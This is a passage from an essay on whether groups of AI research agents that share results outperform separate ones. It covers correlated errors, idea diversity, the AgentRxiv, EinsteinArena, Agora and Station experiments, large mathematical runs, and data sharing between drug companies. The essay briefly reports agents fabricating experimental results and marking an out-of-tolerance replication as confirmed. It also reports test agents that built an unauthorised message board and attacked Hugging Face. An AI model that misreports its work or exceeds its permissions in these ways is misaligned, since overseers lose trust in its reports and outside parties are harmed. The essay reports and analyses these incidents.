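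Similar agents also add less to a group's judgement than their number suggests. Suppose n agents each estimate some quantity, such as the chance that a drug will work. Their errors all have variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two agents. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the group's average estimate is

σ²·[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

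If the errors were unrelated, the variance would be σ²/n. The group is therefore as accurate as a smaller group of independent agents, whose size is

n_eff = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

However many agents there are, n_eff can't exceed 1/ρ.

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2.0 |

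At a correlation of only 0.1, a group of 10,000 agents judges about as well as 10 independent ones.

The formula applies to judgements, not measurements. If 10,000 copies each run a separate experiment, random differences between the samples still average out. But if all the copies choose the same unsuitable statistical test, running more experiments won't reveal the mistake.

A search suffers similarly when agents make the same choices. Say the right approach looks so unpromising that each agent has only a 1% chance of trying it. If 100 agents choose independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will try it. If they fall into ten groups whose members always choose alike, the chance drops to about 10%.

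Copies of a model differ somewhat in practice, because language models generate text partly at random and copies that have read different papers will produce different ideas. Sharing removes some of these differences, though an agent that only reads another's report can still disagree with it.

### How alike AI systems' answers are

How much this matters depends on how similar the systems already are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots. In one test, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time and took 50 answers from each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers described time as either a river, which was more common, or a weaver.

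Questions with right answers show whether models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

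This agreement rate is not the ρ in the formula, and neither study asked the models to do research. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) came closer by having AI systems propose research projects. It combined five language models with five ways of running them, from a single request to groups of agents that debate or compete. Each run started from five related papers, and all but the simplest systems could search for more. The runs produced 219,655 usable ideas in 155 research areas, such as lithium-ion batteries and pancreatic cancer.

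To measure variety, Tang and Yang used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. They then calculated the average distance between ideas in the same research area. The average was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. The AI ideas were less varied in 11 of the 12 broad fields, with mathematics the exception. They were also closer to their starting papers than later human papers citing those same papers were. About 90% of the AI ideas introduced a method that the starting papers lacked, but only 10.5% had a new research question.

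The separate runs did not share ideas but still produced similar ones, so sharing between agents can't have caused the similarity.

The 7.5% gap is modest, and part of it may come from writing style, because proposals that follow a set format are likely to resemble each other more than papers by thousands of different authors. Papers also cite some earlier work for incidental reasons, which would make human follow-up work look more adventurous. Four of the five models were small, open-weight models. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was much more capable, but its ideas had the lowest variety, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for human papers in the same areas. Its ideas were still close to human papers that had been cited about as often as the real follow-up work, so a capable model may have good ideas that are much alike.

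Human scientists who use AI tools also cluster around certain topics. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to search 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and found about 311,000 that relied on AI. Most of these used older methods such as image recognition. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than equal-sized samples of other papers.

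Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other. Hao and colleagues found that papers that didn't cite each other were usually further apart in topic, but the closest of them were very close, which suggests that some researchers were doing the same work without knowing it. In these cases, the scientists needed to communicate more.

The search probably narrows because AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who use it move to those areas. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Scientists who choose AI may differ from those who don't in ways the study couldn't measure. The study also looked at people using AI tools, so it offers little evidence about what happens when AI agents share their own discoveries.

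### One merged mind or many different ones

Variety would be hard to preserve in Patel's automated firm because its central AI reabsorbs what its copies learn. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue against the idea that AI will progress by becoming one enormous mind. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city, not a single meta-mind".

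They base this partly on history, arguing that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting individuals. Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew, language let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing how the whole economy worked.

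Their other evidence comes from language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In a separate study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other colleagues found that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, often wrote this reasoning as a kind of debate, with questions and corrections from different points of view. Developers had not trained the models to do this. When researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, the debates became more common, and encouraging debate improved accuracy on hard problems.

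Evans and colleagues conclude that developers should organise AI agents as people organise courts, markets and research teams, with distinct roles and planned disagreement. An agent with a difficult task could copy itself, give the copies different parts of the work, let them argue and then combine the results.

The historical argument shows that connected individuals can do more than isolated ones. It doesn't show that they would do better than a merged mind, because people and other primates have never been able to merge their minds. The debates inside models are some evidence against connected individuals doing better, because a single set of weights produced all sides of those debates. A company could merge its copies' weights every night and still use the merged model to generate arguments for several positions.

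However, the arguments would start from the same knowledge and might share the same blind spots. A debate also helps more when the participants have seen different evidence. The essay offers a good reason to test the idea of a single mind but doesn't refute that idea, because it reports no experiment comparing merged agents with separate ones given equal resources.

### Keeping the search broad

Using several models instead of copies of one is probably the simplest remedy, and Station, a system for AI research agents, already does this. In Tang and Yang's study, the average distance was 0.554 between AI ideas overall, 0.570 between ideas from different models, and 0.599 between human papers, so mixing models closes only about a third of the gap. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that mixing will help least with the most accurate models, because their errors are the most alike. A laboratory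 that mixes models also has to share knowledge mainly through text.

Dividing agents into separate groups protects differences that already exist. The human experiments by Derex and Boyd and by Bernstein and colleagues both support this. Software agents are easy to separate, so an operator could let ten groups work alone for a week, then have them exchange results. But Tang and Yang's runs were already separate and still produced similar ideas. Groups of identical agents also need different starting points, such as literature, instruments or assumptions.

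Encouraging novelty had mixed results. Tang and Yang included a version of Co-Scientist, a system in which agents propose competing ideas and rank them partly on novelty. The average distance between its ideas was 0.563, slightly above the 0.546 for a single request to a model. Agent Laboratory prompted its agents to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas moved furthest from the starting papers, but they were the least varied of the five systems' ideas, at 0.541. The agents had apparently moved away from the literature in similar directions.

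Rewarding agents for differing from each other might work better than rewarding them for differing from published papers. A laboratory would need a record of what all its agents are trying to do this, so more sharing could broaden the search in this case. Agora's summaries do something similar when they point agents to neglected ideas.

Operators can also tell some AI agents to continue with unpopular approaches, and the instruction alone may be enough. Philosophers of science have long asked how a community can get people to work on theories they think are probably wrong. Zollman notes that Philip Kitcher's answer was to give a large share of the credit to whoever succeeds first, which makes an unpopular theory worth the risk.

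In one of the models that Rosenstock and colleagues tested, eight agents chose between two options and sometimes tried the one that looked worse. When they did so 5% of the time, agents connected in a ring did better than a fully connected group. At 35%, the fully connected group did better. With that much exploration, the agents could see all the results without giving up on an option too early, but they spent about a third of their trials on the option they thought worse.

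## Experiments in which AI research agents share results

The simulated researchers in these models do little more than choose between options. AI research agents can read papers, write code and run experiments, and since 2025 several teams have let groups of them build on one another's results. Most of these experiments have no comparison group that works without sharing, so they can't measure the collective gain G. None is known to test merging weights.

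### Forty papers from one laboratory

Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built *AgentRxiv*, a preprint server where automated AI laboratories can post papers and search for each other's. The laboratories ran Agent Laboratory, a system in which language-model agents with roles such as PhD student, postdoc and software engineer search the literature, plan and run an experiment, and write it up. Their task was to improve the accuracy of a small model, GPT-4o mini, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by changing its instructions and the way it reasoned.

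Schmidgall and Moor had one laboratory of AI agents write 40 papers in a row. Before each project, the laboratory read five of its own earlier papers and five from the ordinary literature. Its best method raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2% by having the model reason along several paths and combine them using signs of confidence. When Schmidgall and Moor repeated the procedure without the laboratory's own earlier papers, accuracy levelled off at 73.4% and 73.8%, with little improvement after about ten papers.

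This is close to a matched comparison. Each project starts from the same weights and learns about earlier projects only from the record, so the 40 projects resemble 40 researchers working one after another. Both versions used the same model and procedure, apart from the extra reading. If discoveries are measured in points of improvement, G is between 2.2 (8.0/3.6) and 2.5 (8.0/3.2).

The second experiment ran three laboratories at the same time and let each read the others' papers as soon as they appeared.

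| Laboratories | Accuracy | Improvement over 70.2% |
|---|---|---|
| One, without its earlier papers | 73.4% and 73.8% | 3.2 and 3.6 points |
| One, with its earlier papers | 78.2% | 8.0 points |
| Three more single laboratories, average | 77.4% | 7.2 points |
| Three sharing laboratories, average | 78.7% | 8.5 points |
| Three sharing laboratories, best method | 79.8% | 9.6 points |

The three laboratories' 79.8% is not comparable with the single laboratory's 78.2%, because the three wrote 120 papers for $279.60 and the single one wrote 40 for $92. The difference of 1.6 points is also only 8 problems out of 500, and three laboratories have three times as many chances of a lucky score.

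The two averages make a fairer comparison. If the three additional single laboratories also wrote 40 papers each, both groups had the same number of laboratories and about the same budget. G is then 8.5/7.2, or about 1.2. The sharing group ran only once, so a gap of 1.3 points could easily be chance. But sharing between laboratories would plausibly add less than sharing within one, because each separate laboratory could already read its own earlier papers.

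Sharing also seemed to save time. The three laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the first single laboratory needed 23. The seven appears to count each laboratory's papers separately, so the three would have written about 21 between them, which is almost as much work in total.

The method that scored 78.2% on the 500 problems also raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on medical licensing questions from 74.9% to 81.6%, so it wasn't just tuned to those problems. But Schmidgall and Moor describe the better discoveries as mostly variations on existing methods. They also found that some papers reported results the experiments had not produced. When code failed, a repair program sometimes deleted the core of the method or printed realistic-looking results in place of real ones. The two researchers checked code and output by hand before accepting a score, but the server made each paper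 available as soon as a laboratory posted it, so an invented result could reach other agents before anyone had checked it.

### Chains of borrowed ideas

AgentRxiv's laboratories were identical and followed one procedure. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser arrangement called EinsteinArena, a website where anyone's agent can work on open mathematical problems. Each problem has a public program that scores solutions, a leaderboard and a discussion board. An agent can download the leading solution, improve it and submit the result. The site opened in March 2026, and by May agents had beaten the previous best listed score on 11 of its 15 problems.

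The clearest case of borrowing concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, six coins fit around a seventh, and in three dimensions, 12 spheres fit around another. Nobody knows the number for 11 dimensions, so mathematicians look for arrangements with more spheres to raise the lower bound. The record stood at 582 for about 40 years and rose to 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, then raised it to 593.

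EinsteinArena asked for 594. An arrangement with any overlap is invalid, which would leave agents no way to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so the scoring program adds up the overlaps:

C = Σ max(0, 2 − dᵢⱼ)

The spheres have radius 1, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of spheres i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. Two spheres overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart, so an arrangement is valid only when C is zero.

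An agent called CHRONOS made the early improvements, but its arrangements were still far from valid. Another, Gradient, found a different arrangement with a score of 0.156, which several agents spent a long time refining. Then alpha_omega_agents found a new arrangement with a score of 0.0119. CHRONOS and an agent called KawaiiCorgi reduced its overlaps while keeping its pattern of 17,088 closely spaced pairs.

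To complete the arrangement, KawaiiCorgi first replaced the score with a smoother function that is easier to minimise, which cut the remaining error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then found that most of the numbers describing the angles between spheres were very close to whole numbers. Rounding them gave an exact arrangement of 594 spheres with no overlap.

The further rise to 604 came from a follow-up project in which Bianchi and colleagues had agents extend the arrangement. The rounding trick took them to 600 fairly easily. The agents then found that the arrangements from 594 to 600 all contained the same 496 spheres, which suggested a deeper pattern, and a search through a wider family of exact arrangements produced 604. The open exchange between agents added one sphere to the record and the follow-up added ten, though the follow-up depended on the rounding trick, which came from the exchange.

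Agents also built on one another's solutions when working on the second autocorrelation inequality, a problem about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The solutions approximate the function with a series of steps. One agent doubled the number of steps to 100,000, four others refined its solution, and one of the four then raised the number to 400,000. Together they improved the bound from 0.9610 to 0.9626. An agent working alone with enough computing power could also have tried more steps.

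The 11 records vary in importance. The record for packing 21 circles into a rectangle improved the total by about 0.0000001. For a problem related to the prime number theorem, the previous best listed came from AlphaEvolve, but Bianchi and colleagues cite this problem as one where people already had much better solutions.

EinsteinArena had no control group of the same agents working without the leaderboard and discussions. The agents' owners also did not have to identify themselves or report how much computation they used. Agents clearly used each other's solutions, but the records may be due as much to the number of people who ran powerful models on the same 15 problems.

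Agora documents its chains more fully, because each contribution names the earlier ones it builds on. The best method for setting the new model's weights had 145 contributions in its ancestry, from 15 accounts. Of the 144 links between these contributions, 115 connected work from different accounts. When an agent set a new record, at least one other account usually built on it within six hours. Later agents also cited failed attempts when choosing what to try.

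Yet most of the progress came before the group reached full size. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the new model predicted text in bits per byte, where lower is better. Random weights scored 3.39, the agents' best method 1.90, and a conventionally trained model about 1.0. An agent first tried copying pieces of older models' weights, which scored worse than random weights. Half an hour later, an agent using the same account switched to imitating the older models' predictions, and within six hours agents using three accounts had developed this into most of the final method. The first 18 scored contributions accounted for about 98% of the total improvement. The other 1,106 lowered the score by only 0.03 bits per byte in total, although up to 13 agents were working by then.

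The agents also duplicated effort. Different accounts posted exactly the same score in 499 pairs of contributions, excluding deliberate checks and pairs in which one contribution built on the other. In 79% of these pairs, the two posts were less than an hour apart. Some of the matching scores may have come from different methods, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that letting agents see each other's work did not by itself keep the search broad. After five days, more than a third of all activity belonged to one cluster of similar ideas.

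The human team then added views of neglected ideas to the record and restarted eight agents with instructions to look elsewhere if one cluster held more than 30% of activity. Within two hours, an agent had made a previously unused part of the network useful, and about an hour later another agent used it to get the best result so far. The team made both changes on the same day, so the run can't show which one made the difference.

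Agents checked 95 contributions by repeating them, some more than once, and reported no failures. In one case the repeated score differed by slightly more than the instructions allowed, but the checking agent marked the result as confirmed, attributing the difference to the hardware. The successful repeats are also weak evidence that the method works on other text, because the agents chose every part of it using the same 200 texts.

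Zhang and colleagues don't claim that sharing made discovery more efficient, and say that measuring this requires a matched comparison. The experiment could have included a second group of 13 agents with the same computers and instructions but no access to each other's contributions. Three accounts found most of the method in six hours, so the most useful measurement would be how long an isolated agent takes to reach the same point.

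### Rediscovering withheld findings

MATH-500, the kissing number and Agora's task all give agents a score to improve. Much research has no such score, so scientists have to judge which questions are worth pursuing. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested agents on this kind of work using three recent conference papers whose findings were hidden. They gave the agents each paper's research question and materials, such as a trained network to examine, but no internet access. Before the runs, they divided the papers' main findings into 33 items. A report got credit for an item only if it stated the finding and supported it with evidence.

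Station is a system of six agents based on models from three companies. The agents choose their own research questions. They can publish papers in an archive after an automated review, post on a forum, send private messages and hold group conversations. A new agent spends its first 20 rounds alone, with access only to notes from its predecessors, so it has time to form ideas before it sees the other agents'.

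Du and Chung added two mechanisms to keep agents from giving up on difficult questions. A supervisor agent makes every other agent commit to a research direction for at least 60 rounds. Every 50 rounds, agents must stop and assess their work as an outside expert would.

The comparison systems coordinate research centrally. In Codex Multiagent-v2, a lead agent assigns tasks to other agents and combines their results. AI Scientist-v2 explores a branching set of experiments through a fixed series of stages. The table gives the share of findings each system recovered.

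| System | Planning in a game-playing network | Patterns in language-model outputs | Memory in recurrent networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 75.8% | 70.4% | 41.9% | 62.7% |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 6.1% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 15.4% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with Gemini | 18.2% | 32.4% | 11.1% | 20.6% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with Claude | 19.2% | 32.4% | 0% | 17.2% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with GPT | 6.1% | 37.0% | 0% | 14.4% |

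Station's lead is large, and its worst run on each task beat the best run of every other system. The grading seems reliable. An AI model marked the reports. An author of one of the original papers also marked six of them, without knowing which system had written each one, and agreed with the model on 64 of 66 judgements.

Du and Chung gave each comparison system at least as much time for running experiments as Station used on average, but did not equalise the amount of text the models wrote. On the planning task, Station's agents wrote 7.5 to 9.0 million tokens and Codex's wrote 3.3 to 4.3 million. On the other tasks, AI Scientist-v2 often wrote far more than Station. Extra writing doesn't explain Station's lead over Codex. After the first 100 of its 300 rounds on the planning task, Station had written 3.2 to 3.5 million tokens and had already recovered 72.4% of the findings.

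The larger obstacle is that the systems differ in several ways at once. Station used models from three companies, while each comparison system relied on one. Station's agents also had a supervisor and a schedule of self-assessment, which the others lacked. The comparison systems shared results too. Du and Chung instructed Codex's agents to keep a shared list of approaches and to exchange ideas once they had recorded independent findings. The experiment therefore compares two ways of organising agents that share results, and has no group of agents working separately.

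In an ablation, which removes part of a system to see what it contributes, Du and Chung removed the supervisor and the self-assessments together and repeated the planning task. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The agents still had the archive, forum and messages, so the drop measures the value of persistence. Even the reduced Station recovered about three times as many findings as the best comparison system on that task. Sharing may be one reason, along with the mix of models and the agents' freedom to choose questions. Du and Chung likewise decline to credit Station's decentralised organisation in particular.

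A direct test would be to close the archive, forum and group conversations while keeping the same six agents and supervisor. The agents would still have their own notes and those of their predecessors, so any drop in performance would come from losing access to the others' work.

Other results suggest that Station's agents made limited use of their shared record. Agents that build on one another's discoveries should keep finding more, but tripling the length of the run raised the average share of findings recovered only from 61.2% to 62.7%. This measure may miss some later progress because it counts only findings on a fixed list. But the agents were also weakest on findings that required several steps. In the task on language models, they recovered every item about the basic pattern but only 18.5% of those about its possible uses.

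The agents also spent effort on poor questions. When one of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the original findings, 75% scored 1 or 2 out of 5. Sharing results doesn't help much if they answer unimportant questions.

### Tasks on which one agent did better

All these experiments leave out the simple alternative of giving one agent the whole budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) included it in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, and gave every form of organisation the same tools, instructions and total computation. The six sets of tasks covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and using a computer's command line. None is scientific research, but several need skills that research agents use.

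The groups took four forms. In independent groups, agents work separately and the system combines their outputs. In centralised groups, agents send everything through a coordinator. In decentralised groups, agents talk to each other directly. Hybrid groups have both a coordinator and direct contact between agents.

| Task | Form of group | Score compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | 80.8% higher |
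| Web browsing | Decentralised | 9.2% higher |
| Planning in a game | Best of the four | 39% lower |
| Planning in a game | Independent | 70% lower |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because different agents can examine different parts of a company's accounts. In the planning task, each step depends on the one before, so agents interfere with each other. Agents in a group also have to share its computation, which may leave each with too little to follow a long chain of steps.

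The planning results show why a high G isn't enough. With a single agent's score set to 100, the independent group scored 30 and the best group, whose agents communicated, scored 61. Sharing roughly doubled the group's performance, so G is about 2, but a single agent still did better than any group.

Groups tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, since there was less to gain and coordination still added overhead. They also had trouble with work that required many different tools, as most laboratory research does. But coordinators that checked the agents' work limited the spread of errors, which multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in independent groups and 4.4 in centralised ones.

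These patterns have many exceptions. The researchers' formula explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best form of organisation for 87% of the configurations they had set aside to test it. More capable models may change the 45% threshold, or make single agents good enough that groups rarely help.

Kim and colleagues attribute part of the loss to communication. A single agent has its whole history available at every step, while members of a group lose some of what they know when they compress it into messages. A copy that could read another's attention cache instead of a text summary might keep more of the history. But direct sharing would not recover the computation that the group had divided among its members, and steps that depend on earlier ones would still have to be done in order.

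Adding agents to a group can also make each one less efficient in practical work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in groups of about eight, and more as the group grew beyond that. Many research projects are easier to divide up than a single piece of software, so we can't infer the best size for a scientific group from this result.

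### Sixty subagents and ten thousand agents

Two mathematical runs in the summer of 2026 used far more computation than any of these experiments. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes both. The first concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that certain points of a function, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved that more than 66% of these zeros lie on the line. The previous best result, from 2020, was about 42%.

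A staff member with no mathematical training had asked the model to attempt the whole hypothesis. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 subagents (agents that another agent starts) and wrote about 31 million tokens. The lead model seems to have coordinated the work centrally while subagents worked on parts of the problem, but the number of subagents doesn't show how much they learned from one another.

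The evidence for this result is strong. Mathematicians read and condensed the argument, and reviewers examined particular gaps. The proof was then written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone has since proved the same bounds by a different method.

The second run concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time, with some quantity becoming infinite, when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. About 10,000 agents produced the proof in 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

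The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the Millennium Prize problems, one of which is whether solutions always stay smooth. The official problem includes versions with an outside force, although most people think of the version without one. On 11 September the institute said that the problem "has apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over evaluation and credit. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

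Independent review of the 166-page report was still incomplete in late September. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the file, but mathematicians also have to check that those definitions match the original problem. Two early papers by other researchers study what the proof depends on but assume it is correct, so they don't confirm it.

The number of agents clearly affected speed. The 10,000 agents each wrote an average of about 41 tokens a second. At that rate, a single agent would have needed about 100 years to write as much as all of them did, though it might have needed to write less. It could have written the 31 million tokens of the Riemann run in about nine days.

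How much sharing contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof is unknown. Gusev and Bernal Neira give the size of the run but don't explain how its agents exchanged results. If 10,000 agents each tried a different approach and one succeeded, the success would be due mainly to the number of agents. If the proof combined ideas from hundreds of them, sharing would deserve much of the credit. A list of which agents contributed to the final proof, like the ancestry that Agora records, would help distinguish these cases.

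The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had also come close to the result. Working with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, they posted proofs of similar breakdowns in two related systems of fluid equations the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says an investigation ruled out any influence from what he had typed into Codex. Until someone establishes whether the mathematicians' work influenced the run, it is hard to say how much of the approach the agents found themselves.

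Large groups of agents can coordinate without anyone arranging it. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests turned a service on their network into an unauthorised message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on it over several days, about 700 of which took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A common goal and a place to write to each other were enough for the agents to work together for days. The incident does not show whether they achieved more together than they would have separately.

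Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran groups of ordinary coding agents in several areas of optimisation theory and physical science, giving them no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, draft papers and proofs that the two researchers expect a full review to take months. They found no major error in the part they had checked. This is further evidence that groups of agents can produce research, but the researchers did not compare the groups with the same agents working alone.

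### A matched test

An experiment could measure the gain from sharing by comparing four groups that use copies of the same model and have equal budgets for computation and experiments. The first would be one agent with the whole budget, the second ten agents working separately, the third ten agents sharing a written record, and the fourth ten agents that also exchange attention caches or merge weights. Comparing the second and third groups would give G for the shared record. Comparing the third and fourth would show what direct sharing adds, which is the part of Hinton's argument that current research-agent experiments don't test. The fourth group would require access to the model's weights and internal activations, which outside researchers don't have for most of the strongest commercial systems.

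The tasks should include some that divide easily and some whose steps depend on each other. Experimenters should also test the agents' methods on problems the agents haven't seen, since a large group that keeps trying against the same test will eventually score well by luck. Because the claim is about speed, they should record both how long each group takes to reach a given result and how far it gets.

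A small gain would take many runs to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a difference δ at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation of scores between runs. The difference between AgentRxiv's sharing and separate laboratories was 1.3 points. If σ is 2 points, which is a guess, a reliable test of that difference would need about 37 runs of each group. At AgentRxiv's prices, 37 runs of three sharing laboratories and 37 of three separate ones would cost about $21,000. A gain as large as the one from letting a single laboratory read its own papers, at 4.4 points or more, would need only about four runs of each.

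## Sharing between companies and laboratories

Copies of a model can share freely within one company, but copies with different owners face more obstacles. Their weights may not correspond, in which case they can share only through text and distillation. Competition and privacy law limit what rivals may exchange, and developers such as OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. But owners who want to share have found ways around several of these obstacles, so whether owners share depends mostly on what they stand to gain or lose.

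### Why owners keep results to themselves

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why information is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge its value until they know it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. If an AI company finds a way to halve the cost of training, it can't show a rival that the method works without giving it away. Patents and contracts help, but they are hard to enforce against a competitor that trains models in private.

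News that a problem is within reach can be useful even without the details. This happened with Navier–Stokes, if Buckmaster is right that OpenAI started its run after hearing of his progress with Alpöge.

The owner of a trained model can partly avoid Arrow's problem by selling the model's answers and keeping the weights. Customers can try the model on their own questions before they pay. Nexithon Technologies' *Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (2026) describes Boltz's move in this direction. In January 2026, a drug company could download Boltz-2, which predicts how molecules bind to proteins, and run it for free. Later that year, six of the 20 largest drug companies were paying for Boltz's platform, which offers newer, proprietary models.

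Partha Dasgupta and Paul David described the incentives in academia and industry in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994). Academic science credits a discovery to whoever publishes it first, so a scientist who keeps a result secret risks losing the credit. In industry, the reward is the profit from a discovery, which secrecy protects. The same person could make the same discovery in either setting, so the difference lies in the rewards. But academics also have a reason to hide unfinished work, because a rival might use it to publish first.

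AI developers respond to both kinds of reward. They want credit for results, which attracts staff and investors, but they also sell products. Anthropic let mathematicians examine its proof about the Riemann zeros without releasing the version of Claude that had found it. Early in 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, published a report on how well its new system, IsoDDE, predicts the binding of drugs and antibodies, but kept the method proprietary. Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose laboratory at Columbia University helped develop an open competitor, told Scientific American that the results suggest "they must've done something pretty novel", but he could not tell how they had done it.

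Google DeepMind had earlier delayed access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins together with the molecules attached to them. It published the method in May 2024 but gave academics the weights only six months later, and barred commercial use. Drug companies responded by paying for an open alternative, OpenFold3. They wanted to avoid depending on Google, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. Openness can therefore benefit a company when the shared product is one it needs rather than one it sells.

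Other developers released more in 2026. The OpenFold Consortium published the data used to train OpenFold3 so that outsiders could repeat the training. Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* (2026) reports that the research organisation Biohub released ESMFold2, another protein model, without restrictions on commercial use.

How much secrecy slows research depends on whether others can repeat the hidden work. Suppose a discovery takes ten steps of one month each, and two companies alternate steps, publishing each result six months late. The nine handovers add 54 months. But if either company could do every step itself, it would finish in ten months without waiting, and secrecy would cause duplicated work rather than delay. The long delays occur when a step depends on something only one organization has, such as decades of private measurements.

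### Ten drug companies and one model

Each drug company has tested millions of molecules, and a rival can't repeat the tests cheaply. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, companies are often unwilling to share even failed compounds.

The MELLODDY project tried to let ten drug companies learn from one another's tests without revealing the results. Its data included over 2.6 billion measurements, covering more than 21 million compounds and 40,000 kinds of test. The companies used federated learning, so only changes to the model's weights left each company's computers.

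The companies jointly trained the first part of the network, which turned a molecule's structure into a list of numbers summarising its features. Each company kept its own private version of the second part, which used those numbers to predict the results of that company's tests. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022) explains that every partner could then use the shared representation for tests that the others didn't know about.

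Secrecy made even the evaluation harder. A model looks better than it is if the test molecules closely resemble those it trained on. Researchers normally prevent this by comparing all the molecules and putting similar ones in the same set, either training or test. But *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* points out that the companies had to hide which of their molecules resembled a competitor's. They therefore needed rules that each company could apply to its own molecules and that would still put similar molecules in the same set across companies.

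Heyndrickx and colleagues (2023), in *MELLODDY*, report that all ten companies' models improved. One measure was the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that the joint model closed:

gain = (new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score)

The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the gain at 4% for predicting whether a molecule is active and 2% for predicting how active it is. These are percentages of the gap between a company's score and a perfect score of 1, so a company that had scored 0.700 on the first task would rise to 0.712, and one that had scored 0.350 on the second would rise to 0.363.

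Another measure, conformal efficiency, rose by a median of 12%. It is how often a model makes a definite prediction when it can label a molecule "active", "inactive" or "could be either" and must keep its error rate below a chosen limit. So the joint model helped more by widening the range of molecules for which a company could rely on it than by improving the average prediction.

These are some of the cleanest measurements of sharing between data owners, because each company compared the joint model with one trained on its own data. The gains were small. Heyndrickx and colleagues found that adding data kept helping but with diminishing returns, and the companies already had a great deal of it. The gains were markedly larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and removes a drug. *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development* notes that even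 companies contributing large amounts of data benefited, which had been in doubt.

The project lasted three years and had an estimated budget of €18.4 million, of which drug companies contributed €10 million, according to World Pharma Today. Bringing a new drug to market costs billions, so a small improvement could easily repay the project's budget, but it would not make drug discovery several times as fast.

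### Private protein structures

A later project reported much larger gains. In 2025, five companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) agreed to train OpenFold3 further on their private structures of proteins with drug-like molecules attached. The public archive of protein structures holds more than 240,000 entries, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* by Apheris, the Berlin company that runs the project. The five companies added 20,167 structures, roughly tripling the relevant data.

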